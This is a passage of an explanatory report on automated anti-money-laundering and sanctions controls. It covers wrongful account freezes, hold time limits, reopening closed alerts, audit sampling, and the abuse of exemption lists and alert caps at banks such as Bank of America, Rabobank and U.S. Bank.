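The bank also needs to tell the customer when it lifts the freeze, because wage payments that bounced won't necessarily go out again automatically.

### Stopping the software from freezing the account again

When the analyst lifts Duarte's freeze on Saturday, the three deposits are still in the data, so if the software runs that night, it will add them up and freeze the account again.

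To prevent this, the bank can store the rule and the transactions with the release, and instruct the software not to act on that combination again. A fourth deposit of $9,300 the following week would be new and could raise another alert, which should show the analyst the earlier release and the reason for it. The instruction should expire after a while, because the restaurant may change owners. It should also stop applying whenever a sanctions list changes, since a supplier the bank cleared in March may be on the list in April.

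Exempting the whole customer is simpler and much riskier. In March 2015, an American Express analyst wrongly decided that an applicant for a prepaid card was not the sanctioned man whose name he shared. The analyst also put him on the company's "Accept List", and over the next eight weeks the man withdrew about $17,600 from cash machines in Germany and the United Arab Emirates (OFAC, 2020). OFAC doesn't explain how the list worked, but it presumably kept the system from flagging him again. If so, the list made the analyst's mistake much harder to catch.

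A bank also has to protect earlier human decisions when it introduces a new rule. When Bank of America launched its filter in the autumn of 2020, it applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, then reversed its decisions and took back the credits. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked it to reconsider. The CFPB called this abusive because customers had no way to protect themselves after the bank had told them their claims were settled.

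The bank was more careful in December 2020. After discovering that for about two months its system had failed to freeze accounts as intended, it froze them in one batch. It left out accounts where a customer's request for reconsideration was pending or where the bank had already reversed its denial.

### How long a hold should last

Whoever sets a time limit on a hold has to weigh the harm of holding an innocent payment against the harm of releasing an illicit one. Suppose a payment has a 2% chance of being illicit. If the bank wrongly releases it, someone loses $5,000, while wrongly holding it does the customer $40 of harm a day, perhaps in late fees and lost trade.

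- Expected harm from releasing it: 2% of $5,000 = $100
- Expected harm from holding it: 98% of $40 = $39.20 a day
- Break-even point: $100 / $39.20 = about 2.6 days

After about 2.6 days, the expected harm from holding the payment exceeds the expected harm from releasing it. However, holding every such payment for 2.6 days and then releasing it without review would be a mistake, because the customers would suffer about $100 of expected harm from the wait and the bank would still take the $100 risk of release.

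A hold is worthwhile only if somebody reviews the payment within 2.6 days, assuming the review reaches the right answer. If reviewers catch only nine in ten illicit payments, the limit falls to 2.3 days. If the bank knows on Friday that nobody will review the payment before Wednesday, it should release the payment on Friday, unless the law forbids it.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. With a 10% chance that the payment is illicit, the limit rises to almost 14 days. If the wrongful hold costs the customer $200 a day because she can't pay her staff, the limit drops to about 12 hours. In practice, harm also doesn't grow evenly over time. A hold may do a tenant almost no harm until the day the rent is due. The $5,000 is also easier to interpret for fraud, where a victim loses the money, than for laundering, where the damage is spread across society.

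Left to itself, a bank may count only its own losses and so hold payments for too long. It can lose money or face a penalty over a wrongful release, while the customer bears most of the $40 a day.

Without a fixed limit, a bank can also keep extending a hold one day at a time, with each extension seeming reasonable. On the fourth day, the earlier harm has already happened. Another day costs $39.20 and might avert an expected loss of $100, so waiting looks worthwhile if someone promises a review the next day. The same reasoning applies on the fifth day and the tenth. A limit set in advance prevents this if the bank hires enough people to meet it.

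British law lets a bank delay a payment for up to four business days if it suspects fraud against the payer. Normally the money must reach the payee's account by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*. The bank must establish reasonable grounds for suspicion by that same deadline, and it may then delay the payment only for as long as it needs to make enquiries, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). A payment ordered on a Thursday could still be held until the following Wednesday night. At $39.20 a day, that is about $235 of expected harm, more than twice the expected harm from releasing the payment in the example.

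### When the time runs out and nobody has decided

The bank has to choose whether its default is to release the payment, to refuse it and leave the money in the customer's account, or to keep the hold and pass the case to someone more senior.

A hold on a possible sanctions match must not expire automatically, however unlikely the match. The bank may not pay a sanctions target any amount, so the calculation of expected harm does not apply. The hold must stay until someone has examined the match and found it false, or a licence permits the payment.

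Payoneer, a payment company based in New York, had a system that automatically released payments flagged by its sanctions filter, without review, during backlogs. OFAC (2021) lists this among four control failures behind 2,220 apparent violations between 2013 and 2018, which Payoneer settled for about $1.4 million. OFAC doesn't report how many of the violations came from the automatic releases. Payoneer now leaves flagged payments pending during a backlog.

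Automatic release has a weakness outside sanctions too, because a surge of alerts may come from a surge of crime, in which case the 2% from an ordinary week is too low. According to the CFPB, the claims that overwhelmed Bank of America in 2020 came partly from victims of identity theft and partly from criminals who had obtained benefits and then filed false claims to get more. A launderer who learns that the bank releases everything after three days can also simply wait.

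If a hold stays in place after its deadline passes, the bank can leave innocent customers waiting indefinitely.

The table gives an invented policy meant to avoid both problems. The example assumes that nobody yet suspects laundering and that no court order or other law prevents a release.

| Reason for the restriction | What to restrict first | Who may release it | If the time limit passes with no decision |
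|---|---|---|---|
| AML alert on a payment up to $10,000 | That payment | One analyst | Release it and review it afterwards |
| AML alert on a larger payment | That payment | Two analysts | Pass it to a manager, who must decide the same day |
| AML alert on an account | Large or unusual transfers out | Two analysts | Let wages, rent and ordinary bills go; pass the rest to a manager |
| Suspected fraud against the customer | That payment, while staff contact her | One analyst | Refuse it and leave the money in her account |
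| Possible sanctions match | Every route to the money | The sanctions team | Keep the restriction and call in a senior specialist |

Under the first row, some illicit payments will go through. The bank accepts this to limit how long thousands of innocent people can be made to wait.

### When there are only ten seconds

An EU instant payment has to arrive within ten seconds. An analyst who needs ten minutes to review it can't meet that limit, so in practice the software must send or refuse the payment without her.

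If the software rejects a payment, the analyst can still override the decision by clearing the payment and inviting the customer to send it again. The money has stayed in the account, so an innocent customer may lose an hour rather than several days. The guard against repeat restrictions has to be in place before the customer tries again, or the software will reject the payment again for the same reason.

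If the software sends the payment, a reviewer can no longer stop it. The bank can ask the payee's bank to return the money or, if the payee is also its customer, freeze what is left. But a launderer can pass the money on through another instant payment before either happens.

Staff therefore have to do much of their useful work before a customer orders a payment. They can clear a regular supplier before the next invoice is due, or limit the size of a first payment to a new payee. Britain allows payments to be delayed when fraud is suspected, which gives staff more time to review a payment after the customer has ordered it.

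The bank also has to decide what happens when its software is too slow. In the 2015 American Express case, the screening system flagged the applicant and declined his application several times. But the foreign bank issuing the card kept resubmitting the application until the system timed out, which triggered an automatic approval. The application reached the analyst only after it had been approved. OFAC called this "a critical shortcoming" of the company's compliance program, though it imposed no penalty.

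If a sanctions check times out, the system should refuse the payment, and retries shouldn't change that until a person has reviewed the case. For ordinary AML monitoring, it may be better to let small payments through by default and review them later. Refusing every payment during a ten-minute slowdown could stop thousands of legitimate payments and catch almost no money laundering.

### Bank of America's missing override

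Bank of America's filter is the best-documented example of automated restrictions with almost no way to reverse them. It was a fraud control rather than an AML system, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. Between 28 September 2020 and 8 June 2021, the bank used the filter's three indicators, which the CFPB doesn't name, and no further investigation to deny about 188,000 claims from customers it had wrongly turned down.

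The bank's argument that the volume made detailed reviews "unmanageable" is only partly convincing. The 188,000 claims averaged about 740 a day over the period. If each review took an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, a little over ninety people working eight-hour days could have handled them. The true workload was larger because the filter must also have caught false claims. The bank would also have had to find and train the reviewers during a pandemic, but it had $2.5 trillion in assets.

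Even with too few investigators to check every claim first, the bank could have let customers challenge the freeze quickly afterwards. In California it instead made the freeze hard to challenge. It wrote to customers that it had denied their claims over fraud or suspicious activity, but didn't mention that it had also frozen their accounts. From December 2020 it sent a second letter about the freeze, several days after the freeze began, though some customers never got one. People who phoned spent hours waiting, and some were wrongly told that the state had ordered the freeze.

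Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department to get their money back. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it answered and resolved 1% of the calls it received. The bank was in touch with the department at least weekly that summer, and the CFPB concluded that the bank knew or should have known that the department couldn't cope. The bank didn't tell the department about the filter or the freezes before starting them.

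Until 18 March 2021 the bank made one exception. It would consider customers who complained of particular hardship, but only if the complaint came through a politician's office, a legal aid group, a private lawyer or the media, and reached the bank's executives. Someone at the bank could therefore reverse a freeze, but customers needed connections to reach that person, and someone about to lose her home over a missing benefit payment is unlikely to already have a lawyer.

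In March 2021, blocks replaced freezes, and customers could clear a block by passing an identity check. This was a sensible way to stop people using stolen identities, who should find it hard to pass. But the check didn't examine whether the disputed transfer had been a theft. A customer who cleared the block could use her card again, while the bank still denied her claim based on the filter alone.

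The CFPB's remedies largely restored the missing steps. The bank may no longer deny a benefits cardholder's claim or freeze her account solely because of an automated fraud filter. It must consider all relevant information, including its own records. With a few exceptions, it must let Californians verify their identity with the bank itself, including in a branch. It also had to assess how the card program would handle another surge in customers.

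The order required the bank to repay the disputed transfers it had wrongly refused to cover, and to pay customers a lump sum for the harm of losing access to their accounts. Customers who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The total harm ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has since ended its companion order, according to Hill (2026) in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*.

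The ban on relying "solely" on a filter raises the same difficulty as the word "meaningful" in European law. An employee who routinely confirms the filter's results would satisfy the ban without helping anybody. The right to clear a block in person at a branch is probably harder to reduce to a formality, because the customer can see whether it works.

### Wells Fargo's oversized freezes

Wells Fargo's fraud controls locked more than a million customers out of their accounts even though employees reviewed the flagged accounts first, so a lack of human review can't explain the harm. According to the CFPB, customers waited at least two weeks on average before the bank closed their accounts and returned their money. They presumably also lost the direct deposits and automatic bill payments set up on those accounts.

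Wells Fargo's main fault was restricting too much money. A bank that doubts one $900 check can hold the $900 and leave the rest of the account alone. Wells Fargo typically froze all the customer's accounts, even though "lesser restraints were available", according to the CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* A mistaken freeze on every account does more harm than a mistaken hold on one check because it can leave the customer unable to buy food.

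The bank agreed to provide more than $160 million to the affected customers, or roughly $160 each. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order still allowed full blocks when they were reasonable and appropriate to protect against fraud. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that the order had ended.

### Wise's working card

Milder restrictions can also be a mistake. Wise, a British payment company, used to suspend a customer's account when its sanctions screening found a possible match, but left the debit card working until staff had resolved the alert. It told the UK's sanctions office, OFSI, that it did this because so many alerts were false and it had a duty to treat customers fairly. That might have been a good compromise for a fraud alert.

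OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023) gives the sequence of events almost to the minute. The customer was a company owned or controlled by someone Britain had just added to its Russia sanctions list.

- Wednesday 29 June 2022, 11:05: Britain adds the person to the list.
- Thursday, 00:59: Wise's data supplier updates its copy.
- Thursday, 04:20: Wise's software raises an alert and suspends the account, but not the card.
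- Thursday, 07:25: an employee of the company withdraws £250 with the card.
- Friday, 05:24: a Wise agent reads the alert, judges it a likely match and passes it to the sanctions specialists.
- Monday 4 July, 11:02: Wise blocks the card.

OFSI criticised both the card policy and the lack of specialists at weekends, but only the card policy explains the £250 withdrawal. The company took out the money about three hours after the alert, and no agent read the alert for 25 hours, so weekend shifts would not have prevented the withdrawal. They would have shortened the period in which the company could have withdrawn much more.

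OFSI rated the breach moderately severe despite the small sum, and published its findings instead of imposing a fine. Wise said the withdrawal took place on the day the person was listed, while the company was suspending the business account, according to LBC, a British broadcaster. According to OFSI's timeline, the withdrawal happened the next morning, about twenty hours after the listing.

Wise now blocks both the account and the card as soon as a possible match appears, and keeps them blocked until its specialists have reviewed the match. This protects Wise against a repeat, but if most of its alerts are still false, the new policy mainly affects innocent people who share a name with someone on the list, and who now lose the use of their card as well. Wise also hired more staff and started weekend shifts for the specialist team. Without those shifts, a customer wrongly blocked on a Friday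 evening could lose all access to her money until Monday.

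## Reopening alerts that the system has closed

A wrongly closed alert, unlike a wrongful freeze, draws no customer complaints. Suppose another restaurant owner, across town from Ana Duarte, really is laundering drug money. His cash deposits look much like hers, so the monitoring software gives his alert a score of 0.04 out of 1 and closes it. An analyst might have recognised the pattern, but none opens his file, and he keeps depositing cash.

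A reviewer has the authority to reopen a closed alert, but she needs a reason to look at it. A subpoena might give her one, or a cashier who has noticed that a customer's restaurant is always empty. Such hints come late and concern only a few customers. For everyone else, the bank has to select cases that the software passed over and give them to her to review.

Reopening an alert rarely brings the money back, but the bank can still report the customer, monitor later deposits or close the account. The 30-day deadline for filing a suspicious activity report in the US won't prompt anyone to reopen a closed alert, because it doesn't start until someone finds the activity suspicious.

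### Four ways to make an alert disappear

Software that closes alerts by score estimates how likely each one is to lead to a report and dismisses those below a cut-off. This mechanism is the easiest to reverse because the alert still exists. Torres and colleagues treat an alert as a bundle that includes the rule or score behind it, the threshold, the time window and the transactions. If the bank saves that bundle with the closing score and model version, rather than only the word "closed", an analyst can check the decision a year later without rebuilding the case from records that may have changed.

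Suppressing repeat alerts stops a customer who has recently triggered one alert from triggering another, so analysts don't have to read the same innocent explanation every week. A bank can limit suppression to transactions that someone has already cleared, as Duarte's bank could do after lifting her freeze. It can also block all alerts about a customer for a fixed period, whatever the customer does. In that case, an analyst can reopen only the earlier alert and may not know about any later activity.

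An approved list exempts chosen customers from some or all alerts. Reopening a case means taking the customer off the list and then reviewing everything they did while on it.

Thresholds leave an analyst the least to review, because a payment just under the threshold never becomes an alert that she could reopen. Someone has to run the old payments through the system again with a lower threshold, and she probably can't order that herself.

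| Mechanism | What an analyst can reopen | What record survives |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure by score | The closed alert | The alert, plus the score and data if the bank saved them |
| Suppression of repeat alerts | The earlier alert | The earlier alert; later activity only if the software logs what it suppressed |
| Approved list | The approval, then the customer's activity since | The list entry, with a name, date and reason if the bank requires them |
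| Threshold | Nothing, until someone reruns old payments | The payments, and past settings if the bank keeps them |

A strict threshold can also look successful to a manager who sees only the alerts. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) tested a model on 1.43 million synthetic transactions. They set the threshold high enough that about nine in ten alerts would be right. The model raised 72 alerts, and 64 of them were laundering. But roughly one in a thousand transactions in the data was laundering, or about 1,400 in the test, so the model missed more than 95% of the laundering transactions.

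### What an 80% cut in false alarms leaves behind

The case for automatic closure rests on results like those in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021). Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells this kind of software. They used about half a million transfers that one bank's rules had flagged over roughly a year, and trained a model to predict which of those alerts were worth an analyst's time. The model cut false positives by 80% and kept over 90% of true positives.

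The model first used about 100 measures of each account's past payments. When the researchers set it to close four in five of the innocent accounts, it kept about 80% of the suspicious ones. Adding information from the network of payments, such as how many other accounts each account dealt with, raised that share by 11.6 percentage points. Adding a measure of how near an account was to known suspicious accounts brought the total gain to 15.5 points.

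For that last step, the researchers assumed the bank knew by the next day which accounts were suspicious, which is unrealistic because investigations take weeks. When they assumed a seven-day delay, the measure of closeness no longer improved on the simpler counts of counterparties. A bank should therefore expect the model to keep about 91% of suspicious accounts rather than 95%.

To see what happens to the rest, suppose that 3% of 10,000 alerts are suspicious, about the highest share that fits the bank's data, and that the model keeps exactly 90% of the suspicious ones.

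- Suspicious alerts closed: 10% of 300 = 30
- Innocent alerts closed: 80% of 9,700 = 7,760
- Share of closures that are wrong: 30 / 7,790 = about 0.4%

Analysts now read 2,210 alerts instead of 10,000, and 12% of those are suspicious instead of 3%. At ten minutes an alert, that saves about 1,300 hours. If the bank uses the time for deeper investigations, it may well catch more crime than it misses in the 30 closed cases. If it cuts staff instead, nothing offsets the crime missed in those cases.

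The true loss could be smaller than 30, because the researchers counted an account as suspicious if the bank had reported it, and banks file some reports only to protect themselves. The Wolfsberg Group argues that a better system may rightly stop flagging some of the activity that the old one flagged, and it advises banks to check the quality of the reports that the new system would miss. That check matters because recall counts a report about $6,000 the same as one about $6 million.

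The loss could also be much larger. Eddin and colleagues trained and tested their model only on alerts that the bank's rules had raised, so the 90% excludes laundering that the rules missed. If the rules and analysts had found half of the laundering at the bank, keeping 90% of that would mean finding 45% of the total.

Automatic closure can also introduce errors into the next model's training data. If nobody reads the closed alerts, the bank doesn't find out which were suspicious. If it then labels them all as innocent when it retrains the model, the model learns to keep closing alerts like the ones it wrongly closed before.

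### Newer results

Later work reports the same trade-off. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of AML technology, cites a model tested at Norway's DNB Bank that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. A bank that let such a model close alerts could therefore miss one suspicious case in five.

Language models can now both score an alert and read its details. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested several on invented customers, some of whom matched people on public sanctions lists. One model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, wrongly cleared 1.9% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. A simple rule that followed the bank's policy and tolerated small differences in dates of birth wrongly cleared a statistically indistinguishable 1.8%. The language model sent 31% fewer innocent customers to a second reviewer than the rule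 did, because it could judge whether two family names really matched.

A third rule in the same test cleared anyone whose date of birth didn't match exactly. It sent as many innocent customers to a second reviewer as the policy rule did, 24.4 for every 1,000 customers screened, but it wrongly cleared 49.1% of the listed people. The test made this rule look especially bad because the researchers had given half of the listed people a small discrepancy. Still, a bank that measured only the work saved could not have told the two rules apart.

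Software can keep watching an account instead of leaving its alert open or closing it for good. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. On live alerts, the share worth pursuing rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%. Analysts who used the system suggested watching weaker cases for a few weeks instead of dismissing them, because those accounts often showed bad activity within that time. The other restaurant owner's alert would then reopen automatically if his deposits grew, without an analyst having to remember him.

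### Sampling the closed alerts

A bank can estimate how many suspicious alerts its software closes by having analysts read a random sample of all closed alerts. Every closed alert must have the same chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores.

Suppose the software closes 30,000 alerts in a quarter, and analysts read 300 of them and find no errors. The software may still have closed other alerts wrongly. If 1% of all closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 5% (0.99^300). A higher error rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate.

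Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 300 alerts from the 30,000 the system closed, and find none that should have stayed open. The number of wrongly closed alerts among the 30,000 may be zero, but the sample can't rule out 300. This figure comes from the rule of three, which applies when a sample contains no errors. Dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate, which here is 1%.

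| Closures read, no misses found | Upper 95% bound | Missed cases among 30,000 | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 500 hours |

In the earlier batch of 10,000 alerts, about 0.4% of the closures were wrong. A sample of 300 closures would include none of the 30 missed cases nearly a third of the time. If analysts find one miss in 300, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, or about 470 cases in 30,000.

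A bank can pool its samples over time. If it reads 300 closures every month for a year and finds no misses, it has read 3,600, which lowers the bound to about 0.08%. This works only if the software and the customers stay much the same, so the bank has to start counting again after a major change to the model.

Many banks also test cases just below a threshold, where misses are most likely. This is a good way to decide whether to lower the threshold, but the cases aren't a random sample. Even if half of them are suspicious, the proportion may be different further below the threshold.

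### When the reviewers have the same blind spot

The rule of three is valid here only if reviewers can recognise laundering. If a bank's analysts have always accepted "busy weekend" as an explanation for a restaurant's cash deposits, a model trained on their decisions will close restaurant alerts. When the same analysts review a sample of those closures, they will accept the explanation again and record no misses. The sample then measures only how well the model agrees with the analysts, and laundering through restaurants can continue undetected.

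If reviewers recognise half of the suspicious cases they read and find none in a sample of 300, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%, or 600 cases among 30,000. If they cannot recognise any, the sample puts no upper limit on the miss rate.

A bank can measure part of this problem by planting known laundering cases in the sample. If reviewers spot eight out of ten, the bank should divide its 1% bound by 0.8, which gives 1.25%, or 375 cases. The planted cases should look like ordinary work, and reviewers shouldn't know which alerts the software has closed, because knowing could bias them toward agreeing. But this method tests reviewers only on schemes that somebody at the bank has already thought of.

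Finding the others requires information from outside the system. Investigators who subpoena a customer's records have usually found something the bank didn't, so the bank can use each subpoena to check whether the software closed an alert on that customer or never raised one. A second detection method can also help if the bank doesn't discard its results. In the sanctions test, a second name search found Turkish spellings that the first had missed. The policy rule gave less weight to alerts that only the second search had found, and its miss rate with both searches was 3.5%.

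The bank should also sample customers who have never had an alert, because reviewing closed alerts can't reveal a scheme that the rules aren't designed to detect.

### Rabobank's verified customers

People can misuse the power to clear alerts as well as make mistakes with it. Rabobank's Californian subsidiary had a "Verified List" of customers whose alerts staff could clear without further review. The list grew from fewer than ten names in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018) with the bank.

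The manager of the monitoring unit and his supervisor told staff to add customers to the list aggressively, and said that a verified customer needed no further review even if his activity changed from what the bank had verified. During parts of 2011, three analysts together had to handle about 2,300 alerts a month, which left roughly 13 minutes per alert if they did nothing else. The manager knew that staff couldn't investigate properly at the daily rate he demanded. Verifying a customer was a quick way to get rid of his future alerts as well as the current one.

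Many of the bank's riskiest customers brought in cash from Mexico, and its branch in Calexico, two blocks from the border, depended heavily on their deposits. High-risk customers, including one of that branch's biggest depositors, moved at least $100 million in suspicious transactions without the bank reporting them or closing the accounts in time.

A second policy concerned customers who withdrew hundreds of thousands of dollars in amounts small enough to carry into Mexico without filing the report that US law requires above $10,000. If a customer said he had split his withdrawals to avoid filing the report, the bank treated that as a reason to close the case and not report him. A menu of closing reasons, like the one suggested for releases, would not prevent such closures if it included unsound reasons like this one.

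The subsidiary, Rabobank NA, pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to obstruct its regulator's examination and agreed to forfeit about $369 million. The charge was for hiding the failures, not for running the list. The bank demoted or dismissed two employees who had raised questions about the AML program, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay Over $360 Million*.

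### U.S. Bank's alert caps

From 2004, U.S. Bank suppressed alerts by setting its main monitoring tool to produce a fixed quota each month, on the advice of the software's vendor. The quota fell from 1,500 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing, according to a statement of facts that its parent company accepted in a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The bank also had 22 separate rules and capped the six that produced the most alerts.

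With a quota, the alert threshold changes automatically. If suspicious activity doubles, the software still shows analysts only the 500 highest scores and drops the rest, so the number of alerts doesn't rise with the amount of laundering.

The bank added a rule that, once an account had triggered an alert, prevented it from triggering another for 90 days under either the capped or the uncapped rules, even if the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report. A limited review of three rules in 2013 concluded that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth pursuing, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives suspicious activity reports.

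Every month, U.S. Bank staff investigated a few cases just below the cutoff, so the bank knew the caps were causing it to miss reportable activity. By October 2009, they had tested 47 cases that year, and 17 had led to a report. In a memo to the chief compliance officer, the AML officer gave this rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. He warned that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should work more alerts, and asked to discuss hiring. Over the year to November 2011, about half of the cases tested led to reports.

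In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers below the line would eventually rise above it and be reviewed then. In the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half did. The bank actually stopped because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it didn't have the staff to investigate. It still had about 30 investigators that year, with over $340 billion in assets.

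A new AML officer arrived that July and ordered an end to the quota. In February 2013 staff replaced it with a fixed score threshold chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The threshold looked like a judgment about risk, but the number of alerts hardly changed. The caps on individual rules lasted until 2014.

When the bank later re-examined samples of past activity, it filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. The suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of those reports. The re-examinations covered only six-month periods, so the bank had probably missed many more. The parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million.

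Nahimana and Gaba argue the opposite, that a monitoring system can't operate if it raises more alerts than investigators can handle. They have a point, since every threshold depends partly on how many people can review the alerts. But FinCEN had already told banks that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless. U.S. Bank's position was especially weak because its own tests showed that the alerts just beyond its cap were worth reviewing.

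A bank that is short of staff can rank its alerts and leave the unread ones open, and Eddin and colleagues note that their score can be used this way. Managers can then see how much work is waiting, and an analyst can still pick up any case, but managers may still not act on the backlog. In June 2013, more than 57,000 U.S. Bank customers, some of them perhaps counted twice, triggered alerts for wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

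### Controlling whoever grants the exemptions

Like the instruction that stops a repeat freeze, an exemption should expire and cover only the behaviour that somebody checked. Duarte's bank might approve cash deposits of up to $35,000 a month at one branch for six months, because her till receipts support that amount. If she deposits $60,000 in a month, the alerts should restart immediately. Rabobank's list exempted the customer rather than specific behaviour, so his alerts stayed off even when his behaviour changed.

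Expiry dates also show a bank how much a long list of approved customers costs, as long as renewal isn't automatic. Renewing 1,000 approvals twice a year at an hour each would take 2,000 hours a year, or about one full-time job. A bank unwilling to pay for that should have fewer approved customers.

A second approval helps only if the second person has different incentives. At Rabobank, the manager and his supervisor both wanted a longer list, so requiring both signatures would have changed nothing. The second approver should work outside the unit that has to clear the queue, and should see the customer's file and any past reports on the customer. Raising a threshold or lengthening a suppression period should require the same outside review, since either can hide far more activity than a single approval does.

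Someone independent then has to audit the approvers. A simple count would have exposed much of what happened at both banks. An exemption list that grows a hundredfold in three years needs an explanation, and so does a monthly alert total that stays near 500 while the bank grows. Auditors should break the exemptions down by who granted them, review a random sample, and rerun the exempt customers' payments without the exemptions. They should also compare the number of alerts before and after a change, because U.S. Bank kept its quota under another name.

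An audit can become a formality, as it did at U.S. Bank. The bank's regulator told it to have its monitoring system validated independently. The employee who managed the system wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, telling the colleague that signing wouldn't mean he claimed to have validated anything. The employee noted that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

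The unit whose closed alerts are being tested shouldn't choose the sample or decide when to stop sampling. At U.S. Bank, the people who ended tests of activity below the alert threshold would have needed more staff if the tests had continued. A bank can avoid this conflict of interest by agreeing in advance how many missed suspicious cases will force it to lower the threshold or suspend automatic closure, and by sending the results to someone outside the unit.

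Executives can also be personally liable for leaving a cap in place. FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for not doing enough after two subordinates told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate.

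## Kill switches: what they stop and what trips them

Analysts can correct the software's mistakes one at a time, by lifting freezes and reopening alerts, only when mistakes are infrequent enough for them to keep up. If a faulty software update wrongly freezes hundreds of accounts an hour, the bank has to stop the software. But switching off an AML system can itself break the law, so the bank faces risk whether the system is on or off.

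How quickly a stop causes legal trouble depends on the system. Transaction monitoring often happens after payments have gone through, so a bank that stops it for an afternoon can check the missed payments that evening and probably lose little. Sanctions screening has to happen before the payment, so every payment that goes out unscreened is a possible violation. A stop of more than a day would also break the EU's daily screening rule for instant payments, even if none of the bank's customers is on a sanctions list.

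### Stopping the action, the decision or the payments

If a new rule at Ana Duarte's bank starts wrongly freezing restaurants' accounts, the bank can stop the software from freezing accounts but let it keep raising alerts. This prevents further wrongful freezes and loses little information, because analysts can still read the alerts and freeze accounts themselves.

Stopping the decision means people take over the decisions the software was making. The bank needs this when the software wrongly closes alerts, because closing an alert triggers no freeze that the bank could block. But if the software closes 30,000 alerts a quarter, reading them all at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or the work of about ten full-time staff.

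The bank can also stop payments until it can check them again. That may be the only lawful choice when sanctions screening fails, but it affects every customer. German banks similarly halted PayPal payments in August 2025, over suspected fraud rather than laundering. PayPal's filters for fraudulent direct debits had failed, according to *Payment transactions affected throughout Europe*. Lenders noticed millions of suspicious debits and halted payments the following Monday. A German newspaper put the total at more than €10 billion, without specifying its sources, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. The halt presumably delayed many legitimate payments, and online merchants had to wait for their money, as TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* describes.

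In 2018, Revolut, a British payment app, stopped its sanctions screening system from automatically halting payments but kept it flagging possible matches for inspection. The system had been flagging too many innocent payments. The head of compliance technology made the change, according to BBC's *What is Revolut?*, which describes a letter that Revolut's lawyers drafted to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Block's *Challenger bank Revolut accused of possible compliance violation, denies allegations* reports that the change lasted from July to September and quotes the lawyers calling the decision "erroneous".

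Revolut disputes that it did anything unlawful. Its chief executive said in a statement to FinTech Futures (*Revolut rocked by compliance and culture criticisms*) that the company had gone back to its existing process until it finished calibrating the new one, and that a review had found no sanctioned transactions. Whether the stop was reasonable depends on what the existing process did with a likely match. If it held the payment, Revolut had returned to a working control, but if it only flagged the payment, an analyst might not have found the match until after the money had gone. It is unclear from the published accounts which it did.

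The FCA's response left little room for switching controls off. It expects firms to have appropriate controls "at all times", according to American Banker's *Regulator circles Revolut following alleged compliance lapse*.

### How much to switch off

A narrow stop does less damage than a wide one, but staff need to know more before they can use it. The table lists the stops roughly from narrowest to widest.

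| Scope | Example | What keeps running | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | The rule that adds up restaurants' cash deposits | Every other rule | Another rule freezes the same accounts |
| One model version | The release installed this morning | The earlier version | The earlier version no longer works with current data |
| One type of action | All automatic freezes except sanctions freezes | Alerts, holds and sanctions screening | Guilty customers can use their accounts until an analyst reads the alert |
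| One customer group | All automated AML restrictions on restaurants | Everything for other customers | Launderers who own restaurants get a holiday |
| The whole system | All transaction monitoring | Only the fallback, the process that takes over the legally required work | The bank misses its legal duties if the fallback is weak |

At first, staff may know that freezes have quadrupled but not which rule is at fault, so they can't switch off just that rule. The best first step is usually to stop all automatic freezes except sanctions freezes, because this needs almost no diagnosis and leaves detection running. Once staff have found the faulty rule, they can switch it off and turn the other freezes back on.

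Trading firms already have screens that offer this sort of choice. CQG's manual *Emergency Controls* describes a page in the company's trading software where staff can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. They must confirm before the page sends the request. An AML version could also show how many customers the stop would affect, so that someone who meant to select only restaurants would notice if they had selected every business in the country.

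### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of a firm that couldn't stop its own software is that of Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, describes Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

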